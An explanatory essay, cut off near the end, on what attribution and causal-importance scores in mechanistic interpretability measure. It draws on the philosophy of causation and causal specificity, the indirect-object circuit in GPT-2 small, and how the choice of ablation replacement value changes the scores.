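# What attribution and causal-importance scores in interpretability measure

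## What a causal score is and what it is asked to show

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the computations inside it. Much of its evidence consists of scores for parts of the network. To score a part, a researcher alters it, runs the network again and measures how much the output changes, or uses calculus to estimate the change without a second run. Researchers treat parts with high scores as important, and often also claim that such a part does a particular job, like copying a name or retrieving a fact. That further claim needs more support than the score provides, and philosophers of causation have long studied how much more.

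*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces the popularity of these scores to 2020, when Vig and colleagues proposed a way to compute them for language models.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Interpretability researchers keep returning to it, partly because it is tiny by current standards.

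A transformer cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). From then on there is one running vector per token position, the residual stream. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back in:

vector after a layer = vector before the layer + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

The vector at any depth is the token's original vector plus everything the layers have added at that position so far, apart from a slight complication from a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) show this in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself.

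An attention head moves information from one token position to another. At each position, it computes a query vector, compares that query with the key vector at every position up to that one, and converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to sum the value vectors and writes the result into the residual stream at the query's position. Where a head attends and what it copies depend on different matrices, so a researcher can study the two separately.

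The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function to each number there, and multiplies the result back down. Each number in these vectors is a neuron. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also look at directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. The weights in these combinations are not part of the original network and have to be learned with an extra tool. Mueller and colleagues warn that this learning introduces its own errors.

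After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token.

Every quantity in this chain is stored in computer memory, so a researcher can pause the run at any of them, read the value, replace it with a different one and let the remaining layers run. Replacing a value this way is an intervention. A component is anything a researcher can score by intervening on it, such as a head, a layer, a neuron, a direction, a learned feature or a piece of the weights.

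### The general form of a score

Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". Suppose someone wants to know how much one attention head contributes to that. The general recipe is

s = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with component S set to h̃))

where x is the prompt, f is the network, h̃ is the value written over S, and M is the readout, a single number taken from the output. In practice researchers average the result over many prompts. Mueller and colleagues give the same quantity under the name "indirect effect", a term from causal mediation analysis, which asks how much of a cause's influence travels through some intermediate variable.

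The usual readout for this prompt is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-2 small has a mean logit difference of 3.56 across 100,000 prompts of this type. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". If overwriting a head lowered the difference to 1.56, the head's score would be 2. Some heads have negative scores, which means that overwriting them increases the logit difference.

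The researcher chooses four terms in the formula. The component can be as large as a whole layer or as small as one neuron at one token position. Layers are quick to test because there are few of them, but each encodes many features at once, so a high score explains little. The replacement value can be zero, an average over many prompts, or the component's activity on another prompt, perhaps one where the right answer is "John".

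The choice of readout can change the result substantially. On the prompts of Wang and colleagues, the model prefers the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but the mean probability of the right name is 49% because other words also receive probability. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task as a benchmark and reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The prompts may differ, but much of the gap presumably comes from how each paper defines success. A head that raised the logits of both names equally would score zero on the logit difference and well above zero on the probability of "Mary".

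The score is also an average over inputs. Wang and colleagues generated their inputs from 15 templates, filled in with random names, places and objects. A head that is critical in two templates and has no effect in the other thirteen would have a low average, and the average alone would not distinguish it from a head that helps a little in all fifteen.

The main methods specify these terms differently. Ablation replaces a component's activity with an uninformative value, such as zero or an average, or removes the component from the weights. Activation patching copies in the component's activity from a run on another prompt, the donor run. Gradient attributions, such as attribution patching, estimate the effect from the slope of the readout with respect to the component. They cover all components in a few passes through the network, but Mueller and colleagues do not count them as strictly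 causal because they estimate the effect without changing the component. An attribution graph links learned features by their estimated direct effects on one another and on the output for a single prompt. Information-theoretic measures express in bits how much the output depends on a component's state when an experimenter sets that state over a range of values.

### Interventions and causes

The subtraction in the formula has a close counterpart in philosophy. On the interventionist account of causation, which James Woodward developed at length, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. A falling barometer goes with storms only because air pressure drives both, so moving the needle by hand would not start a storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions on interventions that rule such cases out. The intervention must be the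 only thing that fixes X. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, and it must not be caused by anything that affects Y by such a route. It must also leave Y's other causes as they were, except those on the path from X to Y.

Overwriting an activation in a running network meets these conditions about as well as any experiment in science. Researchers running a drug trial have to account for placebo effects, in which taking the pill affects the patient even though the drug does nothing, but replacing a vector in code has no such side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes on to define the causal effect of a change in X, under the same background circumstances, as the value of Y with X set one way minus the value of Y with X set another way, which is the formula for the score. The normal run counts as one of the two settings, even though nobody sets the component, because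 setting it to the value it already has would change nothing.

The same entry distinguishes total effects from direct effects. If X acts on Y both directly and through Z, and the two contributions cancel exactly, then intervening on X alone will not change Y, so the total effect is zero. Intervening on X while holding Z fixed reveals the direct effect. Both situations arise in networks, because later layers respond to changes a researcher makes to earlier ones.

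Interventions can also provide evidence about what a network represents that observation can't. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner compare probing, which trains a classifier to read a property off a network's activations, to recovering a word from the ripples made by throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word, but that would be no evidence that the pond represents it.

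A score from a real intervention establishes causation, but this is a weak claim. X causes Y if some setting of X would change Y, and nearly every component of a transformer meets this definition. Any head active at the final position adds a vector to the residual stream, from which the logits are computed, so a suitable change to that vector will change the logits. The clear exceptions are components with no path to the prediction, such as a last-layer head at an earlier token position, which cannot affect the prediction at the final position.

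Philosophers have faced this problem outside neural networks. *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, a blog post, discusses Samantha, who lives in a society that denies schooling to people with dark skin. Her genes for skin colour meet the minimal condition for causing her illiteracy, since with different genes she would have gone to school. Most people will still resist saying that her genes caused it. One explanation is that the relationship is unstable, because it disappears in a society without the prejudice. Stability is one of several properties that might distinguish the causes worth citing. Others include specificity, which is roughly how finely a cause controls its effect, and proportionality, which is whether the description of the cause has the right amount of detail.

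Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that interpretability is most fruitful when researchers identify internal components and also show that these play well-defined causal roles in the system's behaviour.

### Mary, John and 26 attention heads

The work of Wang and colleagues on the Mary-and-John prompts remains a standard example of an attempt to do both. It is famous enough that *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) prints an answer in which GPT-5 recounts the main findings and credits them to Anthropic. (The study came from Redwood Research.)

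Researchers call the task indirect object identification. The sentence names two people and repeats the name of one, the subject, and the model should supply the name of the other, the indirect object. It can do this by finding the names, removing the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, in seven classes, carry out roughly this procedure. They label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

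They worked backwards from the logits. The heads with the strongest positive direct effect are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the Name Mover heads. At the final token, these heads attend to the earlier names and copy the one they attend to. On average, 0.59 of their attention falls on "Mary". Four S-Inhibition heads (S for subject), 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, account for that preference. They attend to the second "John" and write a signal into the residual stream, which enters the Name Movers' queries and shifts their attention away from "John". The signal is mostly about the position of the first "John" in the sentence, and less about the name itself. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) paraphrases the dominant part as an instruction not to attend to the name in first, or second, position.

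Earlier in the circuit, Duplicate Token heads and Induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before. The Induction heads rely on Previous Token heads to do this. Negative Name Mover heads lower the logit of the name they attend to. Backup Name Mover heads do little copying until researchers ablate the regular Name Mover heads.

Causal scores located these heads, but other evidence also supports the claims about what they do. To test whether the Name Movers copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name, and checked whether that name was among the top five tokens. It was more than 95% of the time for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. If the network finds its answer by ruling out the repeated name, then repeating both names should make the correct answer less likely. Inserting a sentence like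 "Mary had a good day" cut the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.23, and "John" received a higher logit than "Mary" on 23.4% of prompts. A control sentence that repeated "John" instead left the difference at 3.64.

Wang and colleagues concede that a person could have come up with the confusing sentences without knowing the circuit. The 26 heads keep 87% of the logit difference when every other head outputs only an average, but a deliberate search found subsets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the full model very differently.

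### Three other ways to get a high score

For the Name Movers, then, a high score comes with a decent case that the heads do a definite job. Without the copying test, the attention patterns and the doctored sentences, the number alone would fit at least three other readings:

1. The component is a bottleneck. The relevant information has to pass through it, whether or not anything is computed there.
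2. The component is an enabling condition. It has to be present for the network to answer properly, but it does not determine which answer comes out.
3. The score is an artifact of the measuring procedure and does not reflect the component's role in the normal computation.

The most obvious bottleneck is the residual stream at the final position. If a researcher replaces all of it, after the last layer, with the vector from a prompt whose answer is "John", the network will output "John". The same replacement works for any task, because the logits at that position depend on nothing else. The residual stream therefore gets the highest score this comparison allows, even though Elhage and colleagues describe it as a channel.

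Early in the Mary-and-John work, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did the task well after they knocked out any single MLP except the one in the first layer. Ablation would give that MLP a far higher score than the other eleven, but it may only be an enabling condition. It may do nothing special with names and just put tokens of every kind into a form that later layers can use, in which case losing it would also wreck many unrelated tasks. Wang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, so it is a guess. Biologists draw a similar distinction in development, which Calcott (2017) discusses in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*. The presence of one protein can trigger the formation of an entire body part, and biologists then say that the protein merely permits the process.

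The interventionist conditions do not protect against artifacts, because they require a surgical change but not a new value that the network would ever produce on its own. Setting a head's output to zero can put later layers in a state that no text would put them in, and they may then fail for reasons that have little to do with what the head normally contributes. Wang and colleagues call zero "an arbitrary value" and switched to averages after zeros gave them noisy results. Scores can also be too low. When backup heads compensate for a component's removal, the component gets a low score even though it contributes to the output in the normal run.

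Comparing two states of a component can't show whether it turns a behavior on and off or adjusts it by degrees. Testing more states can, which helps identify enabling conditions. It is less useful for identifying bottlenecks, because the behavior will also vary with the state of a component that only relays information.

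## Causal specificity, or how finely a cause controls its effect

A radio's power switch determines whether there is any sound, and its tuning dial determines which of many stations plays. Both are causes of what the listener hears, because moving either can change it, but the dial gives much finer control. Philosophers call the dial the more specific cause. The example comes from Woodward, and it is small enough that every score can be computed by hand.

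### Lewis on influence

The idea grew out of a problem with the simplest counterfactual theory of causation, on which C caused E if E would not have happened without C. David Lewis defended versions of this theory, but in *Causation as Influence* (2004, first published in 2000) he describes cases that the simplest version gets wrong. In one, a Sergeant and a Major shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers, who know to obey the senior officer if orders conflict, advance. They would have advanced on either order alone, so neither order passes the test, yet Lewis thinks the Major's order clearly caused the advance.

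An order can be altered as well as removed. If the Major had shouted "Retreat!", the soldiers would have retreated, but if the Sergeant had shouted it, they would have ignored him. Lewis's notion of influence uses this asymmetry. Roughly, C influences E if a substantial range of alterations to C would have led to a range of different alterations to E. *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation* (Jovanovic, 2025) gives the example of Suzy, who breaks a bottle with a rock. If she had thrown it earlier or at another angle, the bottle would have broken earlier or the glass would have flown off differently.

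Ablation resembles the older test. Removing the Major's order changes nothing, so ablation would give the order a score of zero, even though its content determines what the soldiers do.

Philosophers have raised counterexamples to Lewis's theory of causation as influence. Goh (2020) discusses one by Michael Strevens, in which two people fire balls at a jar. Goh argues that even if a published reply to it succeeds, the theory still does not capture how much each shot is a cause compared with the other. These objections matter less for Woodward, who treats influence only as a property that some causes have more of than others.

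### Woodward's two senses

Woodward's main example is the copying of DNA into RNA. The cell needs a DNA sequence to copy and an enzyme, RNA polymerase, to do the copying, so both are causes of the RNA on the interventionist definition. Some theorists of development hold the causal parity thesis, which Woodward takes to mean that no principle separates the causal role of genes from that of everything else in the cell. In *Causation in Biology*, Woodward (2009) offers specificity as one such principle. Changing the DNA sequence changes which RNA the cell makes, while changing the polymerase mostly affects whether it makes any.

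Woodward calls this condition INF, for influence. A cause satisfies it to a high degree if the cause and the effect each have many possible states, and setting the cause to different states produces different states of the effect. Causal specificity usually means this range of influence.

He also describes an ideal in which a cause has only one effect and that effect has no other cause. The link between smoking and lung cancer falls short of this because smoking has many other effects and lung cancer has other causes, such as asbestos. This version of the ideal concerns whole variables, and applying it to a network would mean asking whether a head affects one task or dozens. Woodward also applies the ideal to the states of a single cause and a single effect. Philosophers went on to measure this second version, one-to-one specificity.

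Both senses are easier to state in terms of the mapping from states of the cause to states of the effect:

- The mapping is a function if each state of the cause produces exactly one state of the effect.
- A function is injective if no two states of the cause produce the same state of the effect.
- A function is surjective if every state of the effect results from at least one state of the cause.
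- A function is bijective if it is both injective and surjective.

One-to-one specificity is perfect whenever the mapping from cause to effect is bijective, regardless of the number of states. Range of influence also depends on that number. A bijection between two states of the cause and two of the effect offers far less control than one between a thousand and a thousand.

Suppose the radio has eight stations, and therefore nine possible sounds, counting silence. With the power on, the dial's mapping from settings to sounds is injective but not quite surjective, because no setting produces silence. With the power off, every setting produces silence, so the dial has no influence. With the dial held still, the switch can produce only two of the nine sounds. If the dial is free to move, the switch's mapping is not a function, because "on" can lead to any of the eight stations.

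### Measuring specificity in bits

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, turned range of influence into a number with tools from information theory. The basic quantity is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable:

H(E) = −Σ P(e) log₂ P(e)

The sum runs over the possible states of E, and the result is in bits. One bit is the uncertainty that a single well-chosen yes/no question removes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Eight equally likely stations have 3 bits, because three questions that each halve the remaining options always find the right one. The conditional entropy H(E|C) is the average uncertainty about E that remains once C is known. Subtracting it from H(E) gives the mutual information, which is how much an observer learns about E from knowing C.

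Mutual information by itself measures association, so a barometer reading carries plenty of it about the coming storm. Griffiths and colleagues therefore calculate the quantity for a cause that someone sets by intervention, which they mark with a hat:

I(E; Ĉ) = H(E) − H(E|Ĉ)

This quantity, called mutual causal information, is zero between a barometer needle that an experimenter moves by hand and the weather. It can never exceed the entropy of the cause or the entropy of the effect, so a switch with two states is limited to 1 bit, however large its consequences.

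The calculation requires a probability for each setting of the cause. These probabilities describe how often someone chooses each setting, so a radio's wiring doesn't determine them. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that the specificity of a cause is not well defined without a distribution over its states. Philosophers of biology have variously argued for using the actual distribution, a biologically normal one, or a uniform one, and the best choice may depend on what the researcher wants to know.

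Bourrat (2018), in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, argues that mutual causal information measures range of influence but not one-to-one specificity. He imagines two strains of bacteria. In the first, a gene has four variants, two of which make the bacterium resistant to an antibiotic. In the second, the gene has two variants, one resistant and one not. If the variants in each strain are equally likely, the gene carries 1 bit of information about resistance in both strains. But randomly swapping one variant for a different one changes the outcome two times in three in the first strain and every time in the second.

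To capture this difference, Bourrat uses the variation of causal information, which adds the uncertainty in both directions:

VI(E; Ĉ) = H(E|Ĉ) + H(Ĉ|E)

The first term is above zero when a state of the cause can lead to more than one effect, and the second when more than one state leads to the same effect. Both are zero when each state of the cause is paired with exactly one effect and each effect with exactly one state, so a higher sum means less one-to-one specificity. In the strain with four variants, two variants could have caused the resistance, and the sum is 1 bit. In the strain with two variants, the sum is zero.

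Variation of causal information, in turn, does not measure range. It is zero for a bijection whether the cause and effect have two states each or four, although the mutual causal information is 1 bit in the first case and 2 bits in the second. Calculating either measure from the other requires knowing the entropies of the cause and the effect.

The result for the bacteria also depends on counting the four variants separately. Grouping them into "resistant" and "not resistant" would make the two strains look identical. Bourrat argues for keeping them separate because a comparison between strains should use the same kind of physical intervention in each, a change from one particular variant to another.

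### The radio in bits

Calcott applied these tools to Woodward's radio, with eight equally likely dial settings and the power on half the time. More generally, if the radio is on with probability p, and the dial and the switch vary independently, each station plays with probability p/8 and silence has probability 1 − p.

A person trying to identify the sound has to find out whether the radio is on, and then, if it is, which station is playing. The on/off part has an entropy of

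h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which mathematicians call binary entropy. The station adds 3 bits, but only in the fraction p of cases in which there is a station to identify. The total uncertainty about the sound is therefore h(p) + 3p.

Knowing the dial setting leaves h(p) bits of uncertainty about whether the radio is on, so the dial provides the other 3p bits. If only the switch setting is known, the station is still uncertain whenever the radio is on. That leaves 3p bits of uncertainty, so the switch provides h(p) bits.

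| Probability that the radio is on | Dial (bits) | Switch (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 2.70 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 0 |

The radio is physically the same in every row. The dial is the more specific cause of what people hear in a house where the radio is on half the time, but the switch is more specific where the radio is on a tenth of the time, because most turns of the dial happen while it is off. If the radio is always on, the switch carries no information, although turning it off would still silence the radio.

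The distribution over dial settings matters just as much. If a listener leaves the dial on a favorite station 90% of the time and divides the rest equally among the other seven, the dial has an entropy of only 0.75 bits. If the power is on half the time, the dial carries about 0.37 bits of information about the sound, compared with 1 bit for the switch.

The number of stations also affects the ranking. With the power on half the time, Calcott's dial carries 2 bits if there are 16 stations and 2.5 bits if there are 32, while the switch stays at 1. With only four stations, the two controls tie at 1 bit each. Griffiths and colleagues got the same tie in their simplest model of RNA production, which has four DNA sequences and a polymerase that is present or absent. The intuition that DNA is the more specific cause thus depends on having many possible sequences and a polymerase that is present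 often enough for the sequence to matter.

### Permissive and instructive causes

The difference between the dial and the switch resembles the one biologists draw between instructive and permissive causes. In 1924 Spemann and Mangold transplanted a cluster of cells into a salamander egg and got an embryo with two heads. Biologists named the cluster the organizer and supposed it sent out instructions for building a head. Later experiments found that the surrounding cells could already build one and that the organizer only triggered them, so its signal was permissive.

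Woodward suggested that permissive causes are generally less specific than instructive ones. Calcott thinks that comparing them directly misses the point. He calls this a competitive analysis, because it measures two causes against the same effect and ranks them by the result. In what he calls a hierarchical analysis, one cause acts on the relationship between another cause and its effect. For example, a radio's dial carries 3 bits about the sound when the radio is on and none when it is off. The on/off switch carries 1 bit about which of these two relationships holds.

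In the radio example, there is no strong reason to treat the switch as the background and the dial as the foreground, so Calcott built a model where there is such a reason. He calls it a Waddington box, after the biologist who pictured development as marbles rolling down a landscape of valleys. A ball enters a board through one of two slots, bounces off pins and lands in one of four buckets. The slots represent the presence or absence of an inducing signal, and the pins represent the genes, which stay fixed while an embryo develops and change only over evolutionary time. Calcott simulated all 3,306,664 pin layouts that his rules allowed.

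In the competitive analysis, the slots carry about 0.67 bits about the bucket and the pins only about 0.26, despite the millions of possible pin layouts. In the hierarchical analysis, the effect is instead the whole pattern of probabilities that links slots to buckets. The layouts produce 5,683 distinct patterns, and the pins carry about 8.2 bits about which one results, more than a radio dial could carry about which of 256 stations is playing.

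Calcott also noticed that mutual causal information is 1 bit for two quite different layouts. In one, every ball from the left slot lands in the second bucket and every ball from the right slot lands in the third. In the other, balls from the left slot land at random in either of the first two buckets, and balls from the right slot land at random in either of the last two. Only the first layout is a reliable switch. Calcott calls a cause precise if knowing its state leaves no doubt about the effect, or H(E|Ĉ) = 0, and he claims that none of Woodward's properties captures this.

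Bourrat (2019), in *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction*, objects that one of them does, because H(E|Ĉ) is one of the two terms in his measure of one-to-one specificity. He also defends the competitive analysis. On his account, an instructive cause has a wider range of influence and more one-to-one specificity than the other causes of the same effect, and a permissive cause has less of both.

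He tests this on the eight-station radio with the power on half the time. The variation of causal information is 2.5 bits for the dial and 1.5 bits for the switch. Because the dial has more entropy, he divides each figure by the joint entropy of cause and effect, which gives 0.625 and 0.6. By this measure the dial is slightly less one-to-one than the switch, though it has the wider range, and Bourrat accepts that the distinction "loses its appeal" in this case. With ten or more stations, the dial has the wider range and is also more one-to-one. It is hard to believe that a radio with nine stations has no permissive cause and a radio with ten has one, and the number of stations at which this changes also depends on the share of time the radio is on.

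In his reply, *Further Clarification on Permissive and Instructive Causes*, Calcott concedes that he had not connected precision to Woodward's one-to-one specificity. He also shows that one minus Bourrat's normalized figure equals the mutual causal information divided by the joint entropy. But he sees no reason to merge the two kinds of specificity into a single contrast. DNA has an enormous range of influence and is far from one-to-one, since different sequences can yield the same protein, and both facts matter to evolution.

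His main complaint is about the biology. Bourrat likens permissive causes to background conditions, such as the oxygen around a match, and instructive causes to triggers, such as striking it. But the organizer is a trigger that turned out to be permissive. The puzzle was how such a simple signal could switch reliably between such complicated outcomes. A radio can't represent this because its switch works reliably wherever the dial is, whereas in the Waddington box the pins determine whether the slots work as a switch at all.

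Bourrat replies in *Being Precise about Precision and One-to-One Specificity* that precision is a component of his measure and that the measure distinguishes the two layouts Calcott contrasted. He points out that many biologists do use "permissive" for background conditions. He also argues that a radio with a second dial that changes what the first dial does could replace the Waddington box.

Bourrat seems right about the mathematics. The variation of causal information is zero in the reliable layout and 1 bit in the random one. Calcott has the better case about the organizer, because ranking causes by their specificity for one effect cannot show that one cause set up the relationship between another cause and that effect. Trained networks have a similar structure. The weights stay fixed while the network runs, like the pins, and the activations vary from prompt to prompt, like the choice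 of slot. A single direction in activation space might switch a complicated behavior on or off while carrying at most 1 bit, while weights elsewhere store nearly everything about how the behavior works.

### Scoring the radio like a network

Interpretability researchers rarely start from a distribution over all the states of a component. Their usual methods can also be applied to the radio, where the score is the share of runs in which the sound changes.

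In eight runs with the power on, one for each station, ablating the switch by setting it to "off" silences the radio every time, so the switch scores 1. Ablating the dial by resetting it to station 1 changes the sound in only seven runs, because one was already on station 1, so the dial scores 0.875. With a thousand stations the dial would score 0.999, still below the switch, even though with the power on it would carry almost 10 bits of information about the sound instead of 3. An ablation score of this kind barely reflects how many alternatives a component can select among.

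The scores also depend on the starting runs. If the power were off in all eight, neither resetting the dial nor setting the switch to "off" would ever change the sound, so both controls would score zero.

With activation patching, the result depends on how the donor run differs from the clean run, the one being altered:

| Clean run | Donor run | Sound after patching the dial | Sound after patching the switch |
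|---|---|---|---|
| on, station 3 | on, station 5 | station 5 | station 3 |
| on, station 3 | off, station 3 | station 3 | silence |
| on, station 3 | off, station 5 | station 5 | silence |
| off, station 3 | on, station 5 | silence | station 3 |

If the donor run is tuned to another station, the dial gets the whole effect and the switch gets none. If the donor run is tuned to the same station but the power is off, the reverse is true. A researcher who used only one of these donors would conclude that one of the radio's two controls does nothing.

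When the runs differ in both settings, the scores depend on the readout. In the third row, patching either control changes the sound, but only patching the switch reproduces the donor's silence. In the last row, neither patch reproduces the donor's sound, because station 5 plays only if both settings change. The switch would get credit there if we scored any change in sound, but neither control would if we scored only a change to station 5.

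These results are all correct, but they measure different things. Ablation from "on" tests whether the sound continues when a control loses its normal setting. Patching identifies which control accounts for the difference between two particular runs. Mutual causal information measures how much a control's setting determines about the sound over a stated pattern of use. A researcher who finds that ablating the switch silences every run cannot infer from this alone that the switch selects the station.

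Patching from a single donor run compares only two states of the component, so it can reveal at most 1 bit of influence. Suppose one attention head could pass on any of a hundred names, and another could only signal whether the answer is the first or the second name in the sentence. On a Mary-and-John prompt, with a donor prompt whose answer is "John", patching either head might flip the answer completely. Both heads would then get the same score, although the head that passes on names could carry up to 6.6 bits and the other only 1. To tell them apart, researchers would need to use donor prompts with many different names and record which name the model outputs each time, because averaging over the donors would hide this information.

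Even testing a component in all its states doesn't show what job it does. The cable between the radio's circuitry and its speaker can carry nine signals, one for each station and one for silence, and these map one-to-one onto the sounds. If an experimenter sets the signals as often as they occur when the power is on half the time, the cable carries 2.5 bits, which is all the uncertainty about the sound. That is more than the dial's 1.5 bits or the switch's 1 bit, even though the cable doesn't select the sound.

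## Ablation and the choice of replacement value

To ablate an attention head, a researcher has to choose a value to replace its output. No value turns the head off, because later layers always read some vector from the residual stream, and a vector of zeros is a value like any other. Two reasonable choices can give scores that differ by a factor of nine.

### Four replacement values

Zero ablation overwrites the component's activity with zeros, so the score compares the normal run with one in which the component adds nothing to the residual stream. Zero isn't a neutral replacement, because the later layers were trained with the component in place. If a head adds much the same large vector on every prompt, removing it shifts the input to every later layer.

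Mean ablation replaces a component's value with its average over many prompts. This keeps what the component contributes on every prompt and removes only what varies between prompts. The average may still be a value the component never takes. For example, if its normal values form two clusters, the average falls in the gap between them.

Resample ablation replaces a component's value with the value it takes on another, randomly chosen prompt. The network produces each replacement value itself, but the combination of that value with the rest of the network's activations is new. For example, one head's output may fit a sentence in which "John" came first, while the other heads are processing a sentence in which "Mary" did.

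Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, proposed searching for the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible, on average, to the intact model's. They start from the component's mean value and adjust it by gradient descent. The search doesn't require the constant to stay near the component's normal values, so it too may be a value that later layers have never received.

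A hypothetical attention head shows how much the scores can differ. It writes a single number, 11 if the answer is the first name in the sentence and 9 if it is the second, and the two cases are equally common. Later layers multiply the odds of the first name by 99 for each unit above 10 and divide them by 99 for each unit below 10. The intact model therefore gives the right name a probability of 99%. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far the ablated model's probabilities diverge from the intact model's.

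| Replacement | Result | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | The second name on every prompt, with near certainty | 33.07 |
| Value from a random prompt | Right on half the prompts, confidently wrong on the other half | 3.25 |
| Mean, which is 10 | Both names equally likely | 0.92 |
| Best constant, also 10 | Both names equally likely | 0.92 |

The score of 0.92 is the mutual information between the head's state and the name the model outputs, just under the 1-bit limit for a head with two states. Nearly all of the 33 bits come from giving later layers a number far below any they normally receive. The mean works well here only because these layers happen to treat 10 as a sign of uncertainty. If a later neuron fired only at values close to 10, the mean could disrupt the model more than either normal value.

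### Lost information and unnatural values

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt performance. Deletion removes the information the original value carried about the prompt. Spoofing is the harm caused by the information the new value carries instead. The network may treat the prompt as if it were a different one, or the new value may conflict with information from other components and produce activations unlike any that occurred in training.

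An ablation is called total if the replacement value is independent of the prompt. All four methods above are total, so they delete all the information the component carries about the prompt. Adding random noise to the activity is only a partial ablation, because some of the original signal survives.

Their main result is that no total ablation can give a lower score than the best constant. Resampling, for example, picks a constant at random for each run, independently of the prompt. Its expected loss is therefore a weighted average of the expected losses from the individual constants, which can't be lower than the lowest of them. If another total ablation gives a higher score than the best constant, the excess must come from spoofing, because both discard the same information.

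On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, the optimal-ablation score for the median head or MLP was 33.0% of the mean-ablation score, 17.7% of the resampling score and 11.1% of the zero-ablation score. By this reasoning, almost nine tenths of a typical zero-ablation score did not come from lost information.

The choice of replacement value also changes which components look important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's value with its value on the same prompt with different names. Most of the tokens match, so the new value is usually consistent with the rest of the network's activations, but for many tasks nobody knows how to construct suitable pairs of prompts. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean ablation and for resampling, and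 0.59 for zero ablation.

Optimal ablation doesn't remove spoofing altogether, since every available value may mislead later layers a little. Like mean ablation and resampling, it also gives a score of exactly zero to a component that writes the same vector on every prompt in the dataset, because it replaces that vector with itself. The network might still fail completely without that component. Zero ablation can expose an enabling condition of this kind, but it can't separate the need for the component from the disruption caused by an unfamiliar input.

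### Removing a component from the weights

A researcher can also leave the activations alone and edit the matrices that produce them. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, analyses edits that remove a few directions from a weight matrix. An attention head multiplies its internal activity a by an output matrix W and adds the result to the residual stream. To remove a direction u of length one, the edit replaces W with W(I − uuᵀ), and the head then writes

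W(I − uuᵀ)a = Wa − (Wu)(u·a)

The edit deletes one term, the fixed vector Wu scaled by the component of a along u. It changes every later run at every token position, whereas overwriting an activation changes one run. The deleted term always becomes zero, so there is no replacement value to choose.

Khemais proves that, for a single component on a given prompt, editing the weight matrix gives exactly the same values throughout the network as overwriting the component's output with the matching projected value and recomputing everything after it. In small trained transformers, the two results differed by less than 0.00001 logits. An edit to the weights can therefore put later layers in an abnormal state just as easily as zero ablation can.

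A larger disagreement arises between ablation and activation patching. Khemais considers a network whose decision depends on whether a sum is positive or negative, with each component adding a term. Let cᵢ(x) be the term from component i on prompt x. Take a donor prompt A and a prompt B that the researcher is altering:

- Patching changes the sum on B by cᵢ(A) − cᵢ(B), the contrast between the prompts.
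- Ablation changes the sum on B by −cᵢ(B), which depends only on the component's level on B.

The effect of patching a component and the effect of ablating it don't limit each other. Suppose two components each add 1 on prompt A and −0.5 on prompt B, and nothing else contributes. The sums are 2 and −1. Patching either component from A into B raises B's sum from −1 to 0.5 and flips the decision, but ablating either one on B raises the sum only to −0.5. A researcher would conclude from patching that each component controls the decision, but from ablation that neither is needed. Conversely, a component that adds −2 on both prompts has no effect when patched, but ablating it could flip the decision.

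Khemais found a similar disagreement in one network trained to look up the value that belongs to a key. A marker in the prompt showed whether the key was written as itself or replaced by another key according to a fixed substitution. Patching the output of the first-layer MLP flipped the model's answer in 85% of cases, yet ablating the weights that feed this output left 57% of answers correct. In nearly all the errors, the model gave the value of the replacement key instead of the original. These errors are more informative than the score because they show that the network could no longer decode the substitution but could still look up values.

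In another of these networks, removing one head made the model decode undisguised keys, as if they were disguised, on 93% of the relevant prompts. Removing both the head and the MLP in the same layer had the opposite effect. The model treated disguised keys as undisguised 98% of the time and handled undisguised keys almost perfectly. The effect of removing the head therefore depends on whether the MLP is present, which a single score for the head would not show.

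### How far a piece of the weights can be ablated

The architecture's designers chose heads and MLPs as units, but a trained network's computation may not divide that way. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, try to learn better units from the weights. They approximate each weight matrix by a sum of rank-one matrices, each of which reads along one direction and writes along another.

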